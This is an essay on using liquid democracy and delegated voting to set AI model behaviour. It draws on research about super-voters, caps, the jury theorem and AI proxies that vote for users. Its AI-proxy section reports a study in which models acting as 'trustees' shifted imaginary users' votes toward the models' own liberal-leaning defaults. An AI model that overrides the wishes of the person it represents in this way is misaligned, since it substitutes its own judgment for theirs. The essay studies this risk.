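An expiry date would clear out delegations that people have forgotten. The developer could use a fixed term or a measure of inactivity. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) labels users inactive after 180 days without a login. But expiry favours organisations that are good at sending reminders. Suppose 80% of the patients' association's supporters renew and only half of the other groups' supporters do. The association then has 336 votes, the nurses' body 115 and the safety group 175, and the median moves from 5 to 8. It may be safer if only the permission to pass votes on expires, so that supporters who do nothing keep the proxy they chose.

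### How concentrated votes have become

Kling and colleagues studied Germany's Pirate Party, which adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 to find out what its members wanted. Their records run from August 2010 to November 2013 and cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and almost half a million votes. Most voters held no delegations, while 38 had more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time, as members went from delegating to each other in groups to delegating to a few "super-voters". *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) recounts that one super-voter held no party office, yet *Der Spiegel* reported that his vote "was like a decree". Members questioned whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

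The effect on results was smaller than the complaints suggest. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Super-voters also tended to side with the majority, and on average powerful users reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. The researchers suggest that public ballots and the threat of recall restrained them, but see no reason to assume this restraint will last. Their recount leaves out everyone who delegated, and either more or fewer results might have changed if those members had voted for themselves.

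They also found that, before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random members. This figure is more worrying for questions of preference. If that rate continued, Pivato and Soh Voutsa's corrected weight for a delegate with 100 supporters would be only 100 × (2 × 0.61 − 1) = 22.

The other large body of evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied how DAOs use liquid democracy. Hall's summary, under the same title, covers 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023. Token holders delegated only about 17% of the voting power, often to a few popular delegates, and delegates voted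 on 33% of proposals on average.

Even the largest delegates usually held a small fraction of all tokens, but their share of the votes cast was much larger because so many holders neither voted nor delegated. For example, a delegate with 5% of all tokens casts half the votes if only 10% of tokens take part. Higher turnout would reduce concentration without any limit on delegates. Hall and Miyazaki estimate that websites where holders can find and compare delegates significantly raised delegation and voting.

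The order in which such a website lists delegates can affect who receives votes, though. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) combined delegation records from five DAO protocols with discussions from 14 forums. They describe a visibility bias in which a few highly ranked delegates collect votes whether or not they share the community's views. Hall recommends against sorting delegates by the votes they already hold. An AI developer could list proxies in random order, or start with those whose past votes best match the user's answers.

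DAO voters have one vote per token instead of one per person, so some of the inequality reflects wealth. In their survey, Grossi and colleagues call the shortage of real delegation data a serious problem for the field. None of these studies covers a vote on how an AI model should behave.

### Does the power to take votes back limit influence?

Grossi and Nitsche argue that final weights exaggerate the influence of people at the end of long chains, because anyone along the chain may decide to vote directly. Let *q* be the chance that a person does so. A vote that is *d* steps away from a representative arrives only if its owner and everyone in between choose not to vote, which has probability (1 − *q*)ᵈ. When the representative votes, the expected number of votes is therefore

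1 + Σ(1 − *q*)ᵈ,

where the sum runs over everyone whose delegation could reach that representative. With 10,000 delegators, the result depends greatly on whether they form one long chain or all delegate directly.

| Chance of voting directly | Expected votes, one chain | Expected votes, all direct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,001 |
| 10% | 10 | 9,001 |
| 2% | 50 | 9,801 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,901 |

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that delegates with many direct supporters are a greater danger than long chains of delegation. They warn that limiting how far votes can be passed on could make the problem worse, because people who can no longer rely on a friend to choose a good delegate may delegate directly to someone famous.

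This is a good argument against blaming every problem on chains, but it relies on people taking part often. A follow-up, *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026), shows that a chain of any length adds at most one expected vote if each person has at least a 50% chance of voting directly. As that chance approaches zero, a representative's expected weight returns to the full count.

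In the Pirate Party, members who had delegated at least once voted on a median of 42 of the 3,565 issues in the whole period. That is a rate of about 1.2%, and at that rate a very long chain would be worth 85 votes. The true rate was probably higher, because many members joined late or left early, but it was unlikely to be near 50%. Chatbot users, who haven't joined a political party, might well take part less often.

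The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to vote. Suppose the 10,000 people in the chain all vote on half of the questions, because those are in the news, and none of them vote on the other half. Each person still votes directly 50% of the time. But the representative at the end of the chain casts all 10,001 votes on the questions the others skip, and so casts an average of 5,001 votes per question instead of 2. A company could cause this by scheduling the vote on an awkward clause for a holiday week.

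Voting directly may not protect the supporters of a proxy that passes its votes on, even if many of them do it. Suppose half of the supporters of the nurses' body and of the patients' association vote directly, each for their own proxy's position. The association's delegated weight falls from 650 to 325. But only 115 people vote for 5, and adding the safety group's 350 brings the total to just 465, so the result is still 8.

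Some evidence suggests that supporters watch their delegates. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, found that token holders in MakerDAO, an early and influential DAO, could tell which delegates acted in their interest and rewarded them with more votes. Those holders had money at stake, though, so they had more reason to pay attention than most users of an assistant do. They also rewarded delegates after the delegates had acted. The prospect of losing support may make a delegate more careful, but it can't undo a decision.

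### Naming two acceptable delegates

Gölz and colleagues try to prevent delegates from accumulating large weights. A person may name two delegates they would be equally happy with, and a computer chooses between them to keep the largest weight as small as possible.

In their model, people join one at a time and either vote or delegate to random earlier members. Whoever already has many votes tends to gain more, because more members lead to them. If half of the people delegate and each names one person, the first member can expect about 36 votes in a group of 1,000 and about 1,130 in a group of a million. If each delegator names two people, the largest weight is very likely to be close to

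log₂(ln *t*) + a constant,

where *t* is the number of members. Between a thousand and a million members, the logarithmic term rises from 2.8 to 3.8, an increase of one vote.

The difference is so large because a heavy voter now gains a vote only when both of a delegator's choices lead to heavy voters. If such voters hold a tenth of all votes, a single random delegation reaches one of them 10% of the time, but two random delegations both reach one only 1% of the time. In simulations with up to 5,000 people, the benefit remained when popular members attracted more delegations, and also when only some people named two delegates. Letting people name a third delegate added little. The benefit disappeared when popularity mattered so much that 99% of delegators named the same person twice. Choosing between the two names at random was no better than letting people name only one, and slightly worse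 when popular members attracted more delegations.

Splitting each vote between the two delegates barely reduced the largest weight further. Gölz and colleagues prefer whole votes because each person then has one representative to hold to account. They would also keep naming a second delegate optional, since people forced to name one might add a celebrity who already has too much voting weight to be assigned the vote.

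Balancing weights can change a result without anyone changing their mind. In the case where the patients' association has 501 supporters, the nurses' body 230 and the safety group 269, the result is 8. If 100 of the association's supporters would also accept the nurses' body, the computer moves them there. The association now has 401 votes and the nurses' body 330, and the median falls to 5. Those 100 people agreed to either proxy, but the association's other supporters may feel cheated.

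To avoid suspicion, Gölz and colleagues would assign the delegations before anyone votes and let people who dislike their assignment vote for themselves. This works less well if organisations publish their positions in advance, as they should when users are choosing a proxy, because the developer can then predict how each assignment will affect the result. The developer should therefore publish the assignment rule and ideally let an outside body apply it. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy (2021)* objects that central assignment would mean fundamentally rethinking current practice, in which people choose their own delegates.

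### Caps on weight

A cap limits how many votes one proxy may cast. If the developer sets it at 200, all three organisations reach the limit, so each casts 200 votes and the median is 5. The other 400 supporters don't affect the result unless they can choose again.

The patients' association can evade the cap by dividing into three branches with 140 supporters each. Together the branches cast 420 votes for 8, against the other two organisations' 400, so the result moves to 8. The cap therefore favours whichever organisation splits first. If the others split too, they all regain their full weight and the cap has no effect.

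Individuals can evade a cap too. According to Gölz and colleagues, Jan Behrens and the other developers of LiquidFeedback point out that someone whose preferred delegate has reached the cap can ask how that delegate will vote and copy the ballot. The delegate then has as much influence as if the vote had been delegated, but the records don't show it.

A developer could treat organisations with the same leadership or funding as one proxy, but it would then have to judge which organisations are independent, including those that criticise it. Publishing every proxy's weight and planned ballot a week before the vote would require no such judgment, and would give supporters time to move their support if they thought their proxy had grown too large.

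## Whether delegation improves decisions

A limit on how many votes one proxy holds can also make decisions more accurate, at least when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the medication ballot asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a particular blood-pressure tablet. A large crowd of poorly informed voters can be very accurate, and delegation can destroy that accuracy even when users delegate to someone better informed.

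### The crowd and the expert

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the *jury theorem*. If voters choose between two answers, make their mistakes independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 60% of the time, about 601 vote for the correct answer on average, and the count typically varies by about 15. The majority is wrong only if the count falls at least 100 below that average, which has a probability of less than one in ten billion.

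If all voters delegate to one expert who is right 90% of the time, the group is right only 90% of the time. Each vote is more likely to be correct than before, but when the expert is wrong, every vote is wrong. Delegating to the expert is harmless as long as the voters who don't delegate can still outvote the expert.

| Votes delegated to the expert | Group is right when the expert is wrong | Group is right overall |
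|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 165 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 7% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% |

The damage happens quite suddenly, when about a sixth of the voters have delegated.

Real users are unlikely to be so independent, since a false claim about painkillers can mislead many of them at once. The theorem also works in reverse. If the 1,001 voters are each right only 45% of the time, the majority is right in fewer than one in a thousand votes, and the group would do far better to follow the expert.

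Small groups gain from delegation more easily, though they can still delegate too much. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) gives an example with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. If everyone votes, the majority is right 87.7% of the time. If all three weaker voters delegate to the stronger two, one of those two holds at least three of the five votes and decides alone, so the group is right 90% of the time. The group does better, at 91.8%, if only one weaker voter delegates.

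Splitting votes to match the log-odds weights described earlier raises the figure to 92.7%. The two stronger voters then win whenever they agree, and the other three decide when they disagree. But this needs an organiser who knows how accurate everyone is. A weaker voter who thinks only about their own vote will always want to give it to someone who is right 90% of the time, even when the group would decide better if they kept it.

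### No local rule is always safe

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, ask whether any way of delegating can guarantee results at least as good as direct voting. Their assumptions favour delegation. Voters belong to a social network, and they may delegate only to an acquaintance who is more likely to be right by some fixed margin. Nobody delegates to a charlatan, and delegations can't form a circle. The *gain* from delegation is the probability that the group is right with it, minus the probability that the group is right without it. Kahng and colleagues look for rules with two properties:

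- *Do no harm*: as the electorate grows, any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to nothing, whatever the network looks like.
- *Positive gain*: for every large enough electorate, there is some network in which the gain exceeds a fixed amount.

A delegation rule is *local* if each voter's decision depends only on whom they know and which of those people are better informed. For example, "delegate to a random better-informed acquaintance" is a local rule. Most real delegation is local because voters can't see the whole network and nobody coordinates them.

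Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule has both properties. Delegation fails, for example, in a large network where everyone knows only the same person, who is right 80% of the time, while the others are each right two-thirds of the time. The group is almost always right if everyone votes directly, but only 80% of the time if they all delegate to that person.

A more careful rule could forbid delegation by people with only one better-informed acquaintance, so the proof has to cover every local rule. To have positive gain, a rule must sometimes lead people to delegate. Suppose that under some rule, a voter with five acquaintances, three of them better informed, delegates half the time. The proof constructs a large network in which thousands of voters are in this situation and all have the same three better-informed acquaintances. Since the rule is local, these voters still delegate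 half the time.

In a version of this network with 10,000 voters, 2,000 know the three popular people and are right 60% of the time. Almost everyone else knows nobody and is right slightly more than 51% of the time. A direct vote produces about 5,300 correct votes, give or take 50, so the majority is practically always right. Under the rule, about 1,000 people delegate, 600 of whom would have voted correctly. If all three popular people are wrong, only about 4,700 correct votes remain and the group gets the answer wrong. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, this happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and adding voters does not reduce that probability.

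Many developers would accept a risk of 0.8%. The theorem shows that local delegation has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that delegation usually does much damage. The risk becomes serious with very few popular delegates, and is 20% with only one.

Kahng and colleagues' remedy, *Greedy Cap*, is not local. An organiser finds the voter whom the most people could delegate to, gives that voter some of their votes up to a cap, removes everyone involved, and repeats with those who remain. The rule has both properties if the cap rises with the number of voters, but more slowly than the square root of that number's logarithm. That square root is about 3.7 for a million voters and 4.6 for a billion. The theorem doesn't give an exact cap for a particular electorate, but these figures suggest that each delegate could hold only a handful of votes.

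The proof depends on how close the direct vote would be. If the expected number of correct votes is far from half, such small transfers can't reverse the result. If the vote is close and many people delegate, the improvement in competence outweighs the extra risk of shared mistakes. If the vote is close and only a few people delegate, almost nothing changes. The proof also requires that nobody is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Otherwise, the other votes could cancel out exactly, leaving the result to two people, and a single delegation between them could do harm.

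Greedy Cap is more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a design, because the organiser has to know who is better informed than whom, and a developer who knew that could ask the best-informed people directly. Support-weighted representation also gives representatives far more votes than any such cap would allow. In the medication vote, each of the three organisations holds hundreds. If each is right 80% of the time on a factual question and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time.

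### Delegating to someone who shares the mistake

The impossibility theorem assumes that people can recognise who is better informed. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (2019), Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha argued that people who are wrong often can't. Someone with a 10% chance of being right is, in effect, 90% confident in the wrong answer, so a real expert looks badly misinformed to them. In their model, voters who are usually right delegate to people who are right more often than they are, while voters who are usually wrong delegate to people who are even less accurate. A user who is sure that herbal remedies never interact with prescription drugs might well pick a proxy who says so with more authority.

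Caragiannis and Micha also constructed networks in which the group does better if some people delegate to less informed acquaintances, because this spreads the votes more widely. They proved that finding the best set of delegations is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that people delegate mainly because they trust the delegate. In their example, a student who gets a mathematical question wrong would still delegate to a professor rather than to another student with the same wrong answer. They add that most people delegate before hearing of the question and so have no opinion for the delegate to confirm. They estimate that about 90% of delegations are made this way and that trust decides 90% of the rest, so the critique would affect only about 1%.

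The 1% figure is little more than a guess. Butterworth and Booth extrapolate it from the German Pirate Party, where roughly 80% of votes were delegated at one point and most members had stopped logging in. But the party's data do not show when or why people chose their delegates. Choosing a delegate in advance also does not prevent shared mistakes. Someone who distrusts drug companies will probably choose a proxy who distrusts them too, long before any particular drug is on the ballot.

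They argue more convincingly that people can learn over time by comparing past votes with what actually happened, so that charlatans lose their supporters. This could work for a claim about overdoses, if the developer publishes the figures afterwards. They would limit voting power to deal with the networks that reward delegating to less informed people. On NP-hardness, they say that a group doesn't need the best possible set of delegations if it reaches the correct result anyway. That is reasonable, but it assumes that ordinary delegation is good enough, which is what is in dispute. Zhang and Grossi's method also avoids the computational problem if people can split their votes and the organiser knows how accurate each person is.

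### When delegation does no harm

The final version of *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, which Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues published in 2025, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by analysing a typical electorate instead of the worst one. In its model, everyone can delegate to anyone, so no fixed network forces thousands of people towards the same three delegates. A voter's competence affects how likely they are to delegate and how likely others are to choose them. Voters don't need to know one another's exact competence, and the model counts everyone in a circle of delegations as wrong.

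Delegation almost certainly does no harm in a large enough electorate if two things are true. The largest weight any one voter holds must be a share of all the votes that shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount.

The proof in the earlier version of the paper, Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, shows why the largest weight matters. Let *n* be the number of voters and *C* the largest weight. Suppose delegates make their mistakes independently. A delegate with weight *w* then adds at most *w*²/4 to the variance of the number of correct votes, and all the delegates together add at most *Cn*/4. The share of correct votes therefore typically varies by no more than

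½ √(*C*/*n*).

With a largest weight of 100, the limit is 5 percentage points for 10,000 voters and half a point for a million. If delegation has raised average competence from 55% to 58%, a swing of half a point can't reverse the result. In the medication vote, the largest weight is 420 and there are only 1,000 voters, so the limit is 32 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

Delegation makes the greatest difference when voters are slightly worse than chance. If it raises their average probability of voting correctly from 48% to 53%, a large electorate goes from almost always wrong to almost always right, as long as no delegate has too much weight.

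Berinsky and colleagues prove that three models of behaviour meet both conditions whenever competence varies continuously across the population.

| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Largest weight among *n* voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone is equally likely to | A random person who is more competent | Below *n* to some power less than 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less competent people more often | Anyone, at random | At most a multiple of log *n* |
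| General continuous | Everyone is equally likely to | More competent people are somewhat more likely choices | At most a multiple of log *n* |

The confidence-based model is perhaps the most surprising, because the group's decisions improve even though people choose their delegates at random. It works because those who keep their votes are more competent than average, so a random delegate tends to be more competent than the person who delegated.

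The upward model is equivalent to the process that Gölz and colleagues studied. In that process, the first member of a group of a million can expect about 1,130 votes. This is only about 0.1% of the total, and the share falls as the group grows.

In these models, people choose delegates according to competence or at random, so nobody attracts votes simply because they are famous, already have many votes or appear at the top of a list. In the general model, the most attractive delegate can be only a fixed number of times more likely to be chosen than the least attractive. A developer that offers a list of three organisations breaks this condition, since each will hold a large share of the votes however big the electorate is. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a system in which users delegate to people they know than to one in which they choose among a few well-known organisations.

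### Experiments with people who knew each other

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 people, in groups of 14 to 50 who already knew one another. Each task had eight questions on one topic, such as naming the country where a landmark stands or predicting football results. Participants read a description of the topic and then either answered the questions or named someone in the group to answer for them. At the end, the researchers asked those who had delegated to answer the questions themselves, to compare delegation with direct voting by the same people.

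Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%), with rates ranging from 22% to 80% across topics. People who knew less about a topic delegated more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.17), and knowledge accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who delegated. People who knew more received more delegations.

Votes were usually spread out. Only about 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, and there were just four circles, each consisting of two people who delegated to each other. But in one experiment a single participant received more than half of the votes. In groups this small, one popular person can remove most of the benefit of having a crowd, even if the theorem holds for large electorates.

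Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation improved the groups' collective judgment. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022, revised 2026) that the same groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly with delegation than with majority voting. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about whom people choose than about how much the choice helps. They show that people can identify competence among their acquaintances to some extent, but users choosing among strangers on a website may find this harder.

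### Experiments with known experts

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate the right amount when everyone knows who the experts are. In their setting, every voter wants the correct answer, and non-experts' accuracy ranges from a coin toss up to the experts' level. They first proved that any group with at least two non-experts has an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour, in which some people delegate and the group is right more often than if everyone votes. Delegation can help because somebody whose information is barely better than a coin toss loses almost nothing by delegating.

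People should delegate sparingly. In a group of five with one expert who is right 70% of the time and four others who are right between 50% and 70% of the time, only those below about 54% should delegate, or roughly one in five non-experts. The group is then right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone votes and 70% if everyone follows the expert. In a group of fifteen with three experts, only about one in six non-experts should delegate, which raises the group's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.3%. These gains of little more than one percentage point assume that people delegate optimally.

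In the first experiment, 300 people, mostly students, tried to find which of two boxes held a prize. Each saw a message recommending a box, along with the probability that the recommendation was correct. Non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert in some sessions, and vote or abstain in others.

People delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as the theory recommended. Mooers and colleagues suggest that people make different comparisons in the two cases. Someone considering delegation compares their own message, which might be 55% accurate, with the expert's, which is 70% accurate, and finds the decision easy. They may not consider that others are making the same choice, leaving several independent messages unused. Someone considering abstention has to think about everyone who will still vote.

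The effect on results was too small to detect directly, because delegation and majority voting led to the same decision more than 70% of the time. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling their participants into new groups, and compared the two methods where they disagreed. Majority voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of these simulations for groups of five and in 67% for groups of fifteen. This is only modest evidence against delegation, because resampling the same people can't show how other people would have behaved.

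The second experiment provides stronger evidence and uses a more realistic task. Its 550 participants, recruited online, watched 300 moving dots for one second. Only 3% or 5% of the dots moved consistently left or right, and participants had to say in which direction. They could then vote or, depending on their group, delegate or abstain. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent scores, and nobody knew exactly how accurate anyone was.

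Even without percentages to compare, people delegated much more often than others abstained, and more than twice as often in groups of five. When delegation and majority voting disagreed, majority voting was right more often in 87% of the resampled experiments for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for a group of 125. Abstention came much closer to majority voting.

One reason is that the experts were not much better than everyone else. In the groups of 5 and 15, they were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. If five such people vote independently, the majority is right about 67% of the time, so handing the decision to the expert makes it less likely to be right. Individual accuracy also only weakly predicted who delegated. About one person in ten did worse than chance over 120 attempts, which suggests that the usual assumption that voters do better than chance is too generous.

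For a factual question about medicines, the gap between a pharmacist and a typical user is probably much wider than five points, so delegation could help more. But a developer should still put "I don't know" next to "delegate" on the ballot, because it's an easy way to keep guesses out of the count without giving more votes to one proxy.

### Partisans and truth-seekers

All these experiments gave everyone in a group the same goal. On a real ballot about model behaviour, some voters want whatever the evidence supports, while others want a particular result regardless. In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) call the first group truth-seekers and the second partisans.

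Suppose 1,000 users must decide whether the assistant should keep refusing to state the maximum dose of a certain prescription drug. Whatever the evidence, 400 want to drop the refusal and 350 want to keep it. The other 250 want whichever option causes less harm, and each judges this correctly 60% of the time.

If dropping the refusal is less harmful, about 150 truth-seekers vote to drop it, and the correct side wins by 550 to 450. If keeping it is less harmful, the expected result is a 500–500 tie, so the correct side wins about half the time. If both possibilities are equally likely, a direct vote is right about 75% of the time. If all 250 truth-seekers instead delegate to a pharmacologist who shares their goal and is right 90% of the time, the result is right 90% of the time.

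But the pharmacologist might secretly be a partisan. In this example, a partisan supports the correct side only half the time, so delegation is worse than direct voting if the risk of choosing one exceeds 37.5%. A proxy's expertise doesn't show whether the proxy is a partisan, and an organisation that depends on a drug company for funding may know more about the drug than anyone else.

Despite this risk, Dhillon and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is always at least as good as the best one under direct voting or with a fixed set of representatives. The proof is simple when everyone's preferences and accuracy are public, because voters who may delegate can still do everything they could do before. The result also holds when that information is private, but the proof is harder.

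The best equilibrium may be difficult to reach. In the example, the truth-seekers could do better than 90% without delegation. If 50 of them always voted to keep the refusal, cancelling the partisans' lead, and the other 200 followed their own judgment, the result would be right about 99.8% of the time. But somebody would need to know the size of each camp, and 50 people would have to ignore what they believed. Delegation can make coordination easier. Dhillon and colleagues show that if everyone knows one truth-seeker is well enough informed, simple reasoning leads the others to delegate to that person, which gives the best possible result.

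Delegation also creates bad equilibria. If nearly everyone has delegated to the same few people, no single voter can change the result by taking their vote back, so nobody has a reason to go first. Students in Mooers and colleagues' experiments also delegated too much, but probably because of a simpler mistake.

### Putting the facts and the values on separate ballots

Most questions about how a model should behave do not divide users neatly into partisans and truth-seekers. Two users may both care about evidence and still disagree after seeing it, because one accepts more risk than the other. Suppose stating maximum doses would cause three extra overdoses for every 100,000 requests. A user who would accept four wants the assistant to answer, and a user who would accept only one wants it to refuse. A partisan would accept either no overdoses or any number of them.

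A single yes-or-no ballot mixes the two judgments. A user who would accept four overdoses will vote no if they wrongly believe the figure is six, and the developer can't tell whether that user needs better information or is more cautious. The jury theorem and the results that build on it apply only to the estimate of three, not to the acceptable number.

Asking separately about the harm and the acceptable risk, as suggested earlier, avoids this confusion. Users could delegate the question about harm or skip it, or the developer could measure the harm in a limited trial. On acceptable risk, suppose the patients' association would accept 10 additional overdoses, the nurses' body 4 and the safety group 1. The weighted median is 4.

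If the estimate is three, the assistant states the dose because proxies with 650 of the 1,000 votes accept that result. If later evidence raises the estimate to six, the assistant refuses because only the association, with 420 votes, would accept that many. Nobody has to vote again, since the users' values haven't changed.

Concentrating weight in a few proxies causes different problems for the factual estimate and the vote on acceptable risk. A factual estimate gets worse if one proxy's mistake replaces hundreds of independent judgments. In the vote on acceptable risk, three proxies can represent 1,000 users well if each user's proxy would accept about as many overdoses as the user would. The danger there is a poor match between users and proxies, which the experiments with boxes and moving dots could not test.

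Separate ballots also make hidden bias easier to detect. An organisation that wants the refusal dropped has to publish an estimate, so it can no longer hide that preference in an optimistic claim about safety. If it predicts one overdose per 100,000 requests and the trial finds six, its supporters can see the error and decide whether to trust its next estimate.

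## Using an AI system as one's representative

A user may find that no organisation on a short list shares their views on every question. A language model could instead act as the user's proxy, learning their views from an interview or past choices and then voting on their behalf. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, distinguish this from ordinary proxy voting, in which people choose among existing representatives.

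The main argument for AI proxies is that people have little attention to spare. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that votes when the user's past choices make their position clear and asks them when it is unsure. People could then vote on hundreds of questions, with more options than yes and no. The excerpt argues for this without experimental evidence, and it also lists dangers. The proxy might misread the user, share its builder's bias or be hacked, and people who never have to discuss an issue might stop forming opinions about it.

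### Building a proxy

The most detailed design is for shareholders. Investment funds hold shares for millions of people, but the managers usually cast the votes. Some funds now let investors choose a ready-made voting policy, yet only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot at the fund manager Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes interviewing investors and using a model to predict their votes. The fund could put each interview into a general model's prompt, or fine-tune a model by training it further on people's past choices. Fine-tuning may be more accurate on familiar subjects but less reliable on new ones. Investors would hear how their proxy voted and why, and could correct it. Nobody has yet tested the design on real investors.

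For each investor *i*, the model estimates the probability *π*ᵢ that they would support a proposal. The fund then adds up

Σ *v*ᵢ*π*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the investor's share of the fund. An AI developer could give every user the same *v*ᵢ. The proposal also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no first, which can reverse the result. Suppose the model gives 600 users a 55% chance of supporting a clause and 400 users a 10% chance. After rounding, the clause passes by 600 to 400. Without rounding, it has 600 × 0.55 + 400 × 0.10 = 370 votes and fails. If the probabilities are accurate, 370 is also what a direct vote would produce on average, so the developer should not round. The 600 users near 50% are also the ones whom the proxy ought to ask.

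### Testing whether it votes as the user would

The simplest test is to hide some of a person's choices from the model and see whether it can predict them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, did this with 67 proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals, and six fine-tuned models predicted the hidden choices. The models were more accurate than a "bundle rule" which assumes that left-wing and right-wing voters always prefer the proposals of their side's candidate. A personal model can therefore detect disagreements that a proxy chosen by party would miss. But the bundle rule is a weak baseline, because people choosing a proxy can consider much more than whether the proxy is left-wing or right-wing.

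How closely a model's choices match a voter's depends heavily on the ballot. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared models' choices with those of real voters. The match was 84.5% for American presidential elections with two candidates. For a Swiss city's budget ballot with many projects, it was 28% in a survey and under 6% in the actual vote. These were older models, but a developer with several draft clauses on the ballot should not rely on a test with yes-or-no questions.

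Giving an AI more information about a person doesn't always make it more accurate. Toubia (2025) found that AI "twins" with detailed information about a person were no more accurate than personas based on demographics alone, although they were better at capturing how people differed from one another. The twins were less accurate on political questions, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

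A test can also measure groups instead of individuals. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* tests whether a model can predict how a group will divide on a new question from the group's profile and past answers. A model can pass this test and still represent individuals badly. Suppose 600 users want yes and 400 want no. If the model predicted yes for all 400 opponents and no for 400 of the supporters, it would get the split exactly right but 800 individuals wrong.

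Jarrett and colleagues proposed that the group should reach the same result with the proxy as it would with the person (summarised in *Habermolt*; Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). A single proxy can meet this standard too easily in a large vote. If one AI proxy in the medication vote chose 0 for a user who wanted 8, the median would still be 5. To test the proxies, the developer would have to replace many users at once and also check individual votes.

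### Following wishes or serving interests

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who use their own judgment about what is best for their constituents. This sense of "delegate" is narrower than the one used in liquid democracy. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four models and 100 imaginary Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written.

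As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed. In one version, it gave separate scores for the short and the long term, and the researchers combined them as

*α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score.

The option with the higher total got the vote. For example, Claude predicted that Maria, a Republican who looks after elderly parents, would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. Maria's vote therefore changes from no to yes when *α* falls below one half.

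Each model also produced a default view of every policy when given no biography. On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that favoured the long term matched this default more often than delegates did.

| Model | Agreement as delegate | Agreement as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

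The defaults leaned liberal, and the change mainly affected people who disagreed with them. Agreement rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. Agreement also rose more for low-income people than for high-income people.

On five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change, three of the four models moved closer to the experts' views when acting as trustees. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias. However, the models' defaults matched the experts' views on these topics, so the better-informed votes and the bias could both come from the models moving towards their defaults. The people they represented were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the trustee served their interests.

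A user who wants the medication assistant at 8 might therefore get a vote for 4 from a trustee whose training favours caution. This is an inference from the American policy questions, but a developer should at least tell users which role their proxy has. With separate ballots for facts and values, the model could estimate how many overdoses a rule would cause and still follow the user's limit on how many are acceptable.

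### How much people tell their proxies

Even a proxy that only follows instructions needs to know what the user wants. Chen and colleagues model two people who each decide how much to reveal. The model starts from a general assumption about the population, *μ*. If a person's true position is *θ*, their proxy's expected position is

*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The result is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each person wants it close to their own position but also wants to spare themselves the effort of explaining, which grows without limit as they approach full disclosure.

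Suppose *μ* is 5 on the medication scale. With the effort formula that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, a person whose position is three points from 5 reveals a share *r* of their information such that

3 × (distance between their position and the result) = 1 / (1 − *r*).

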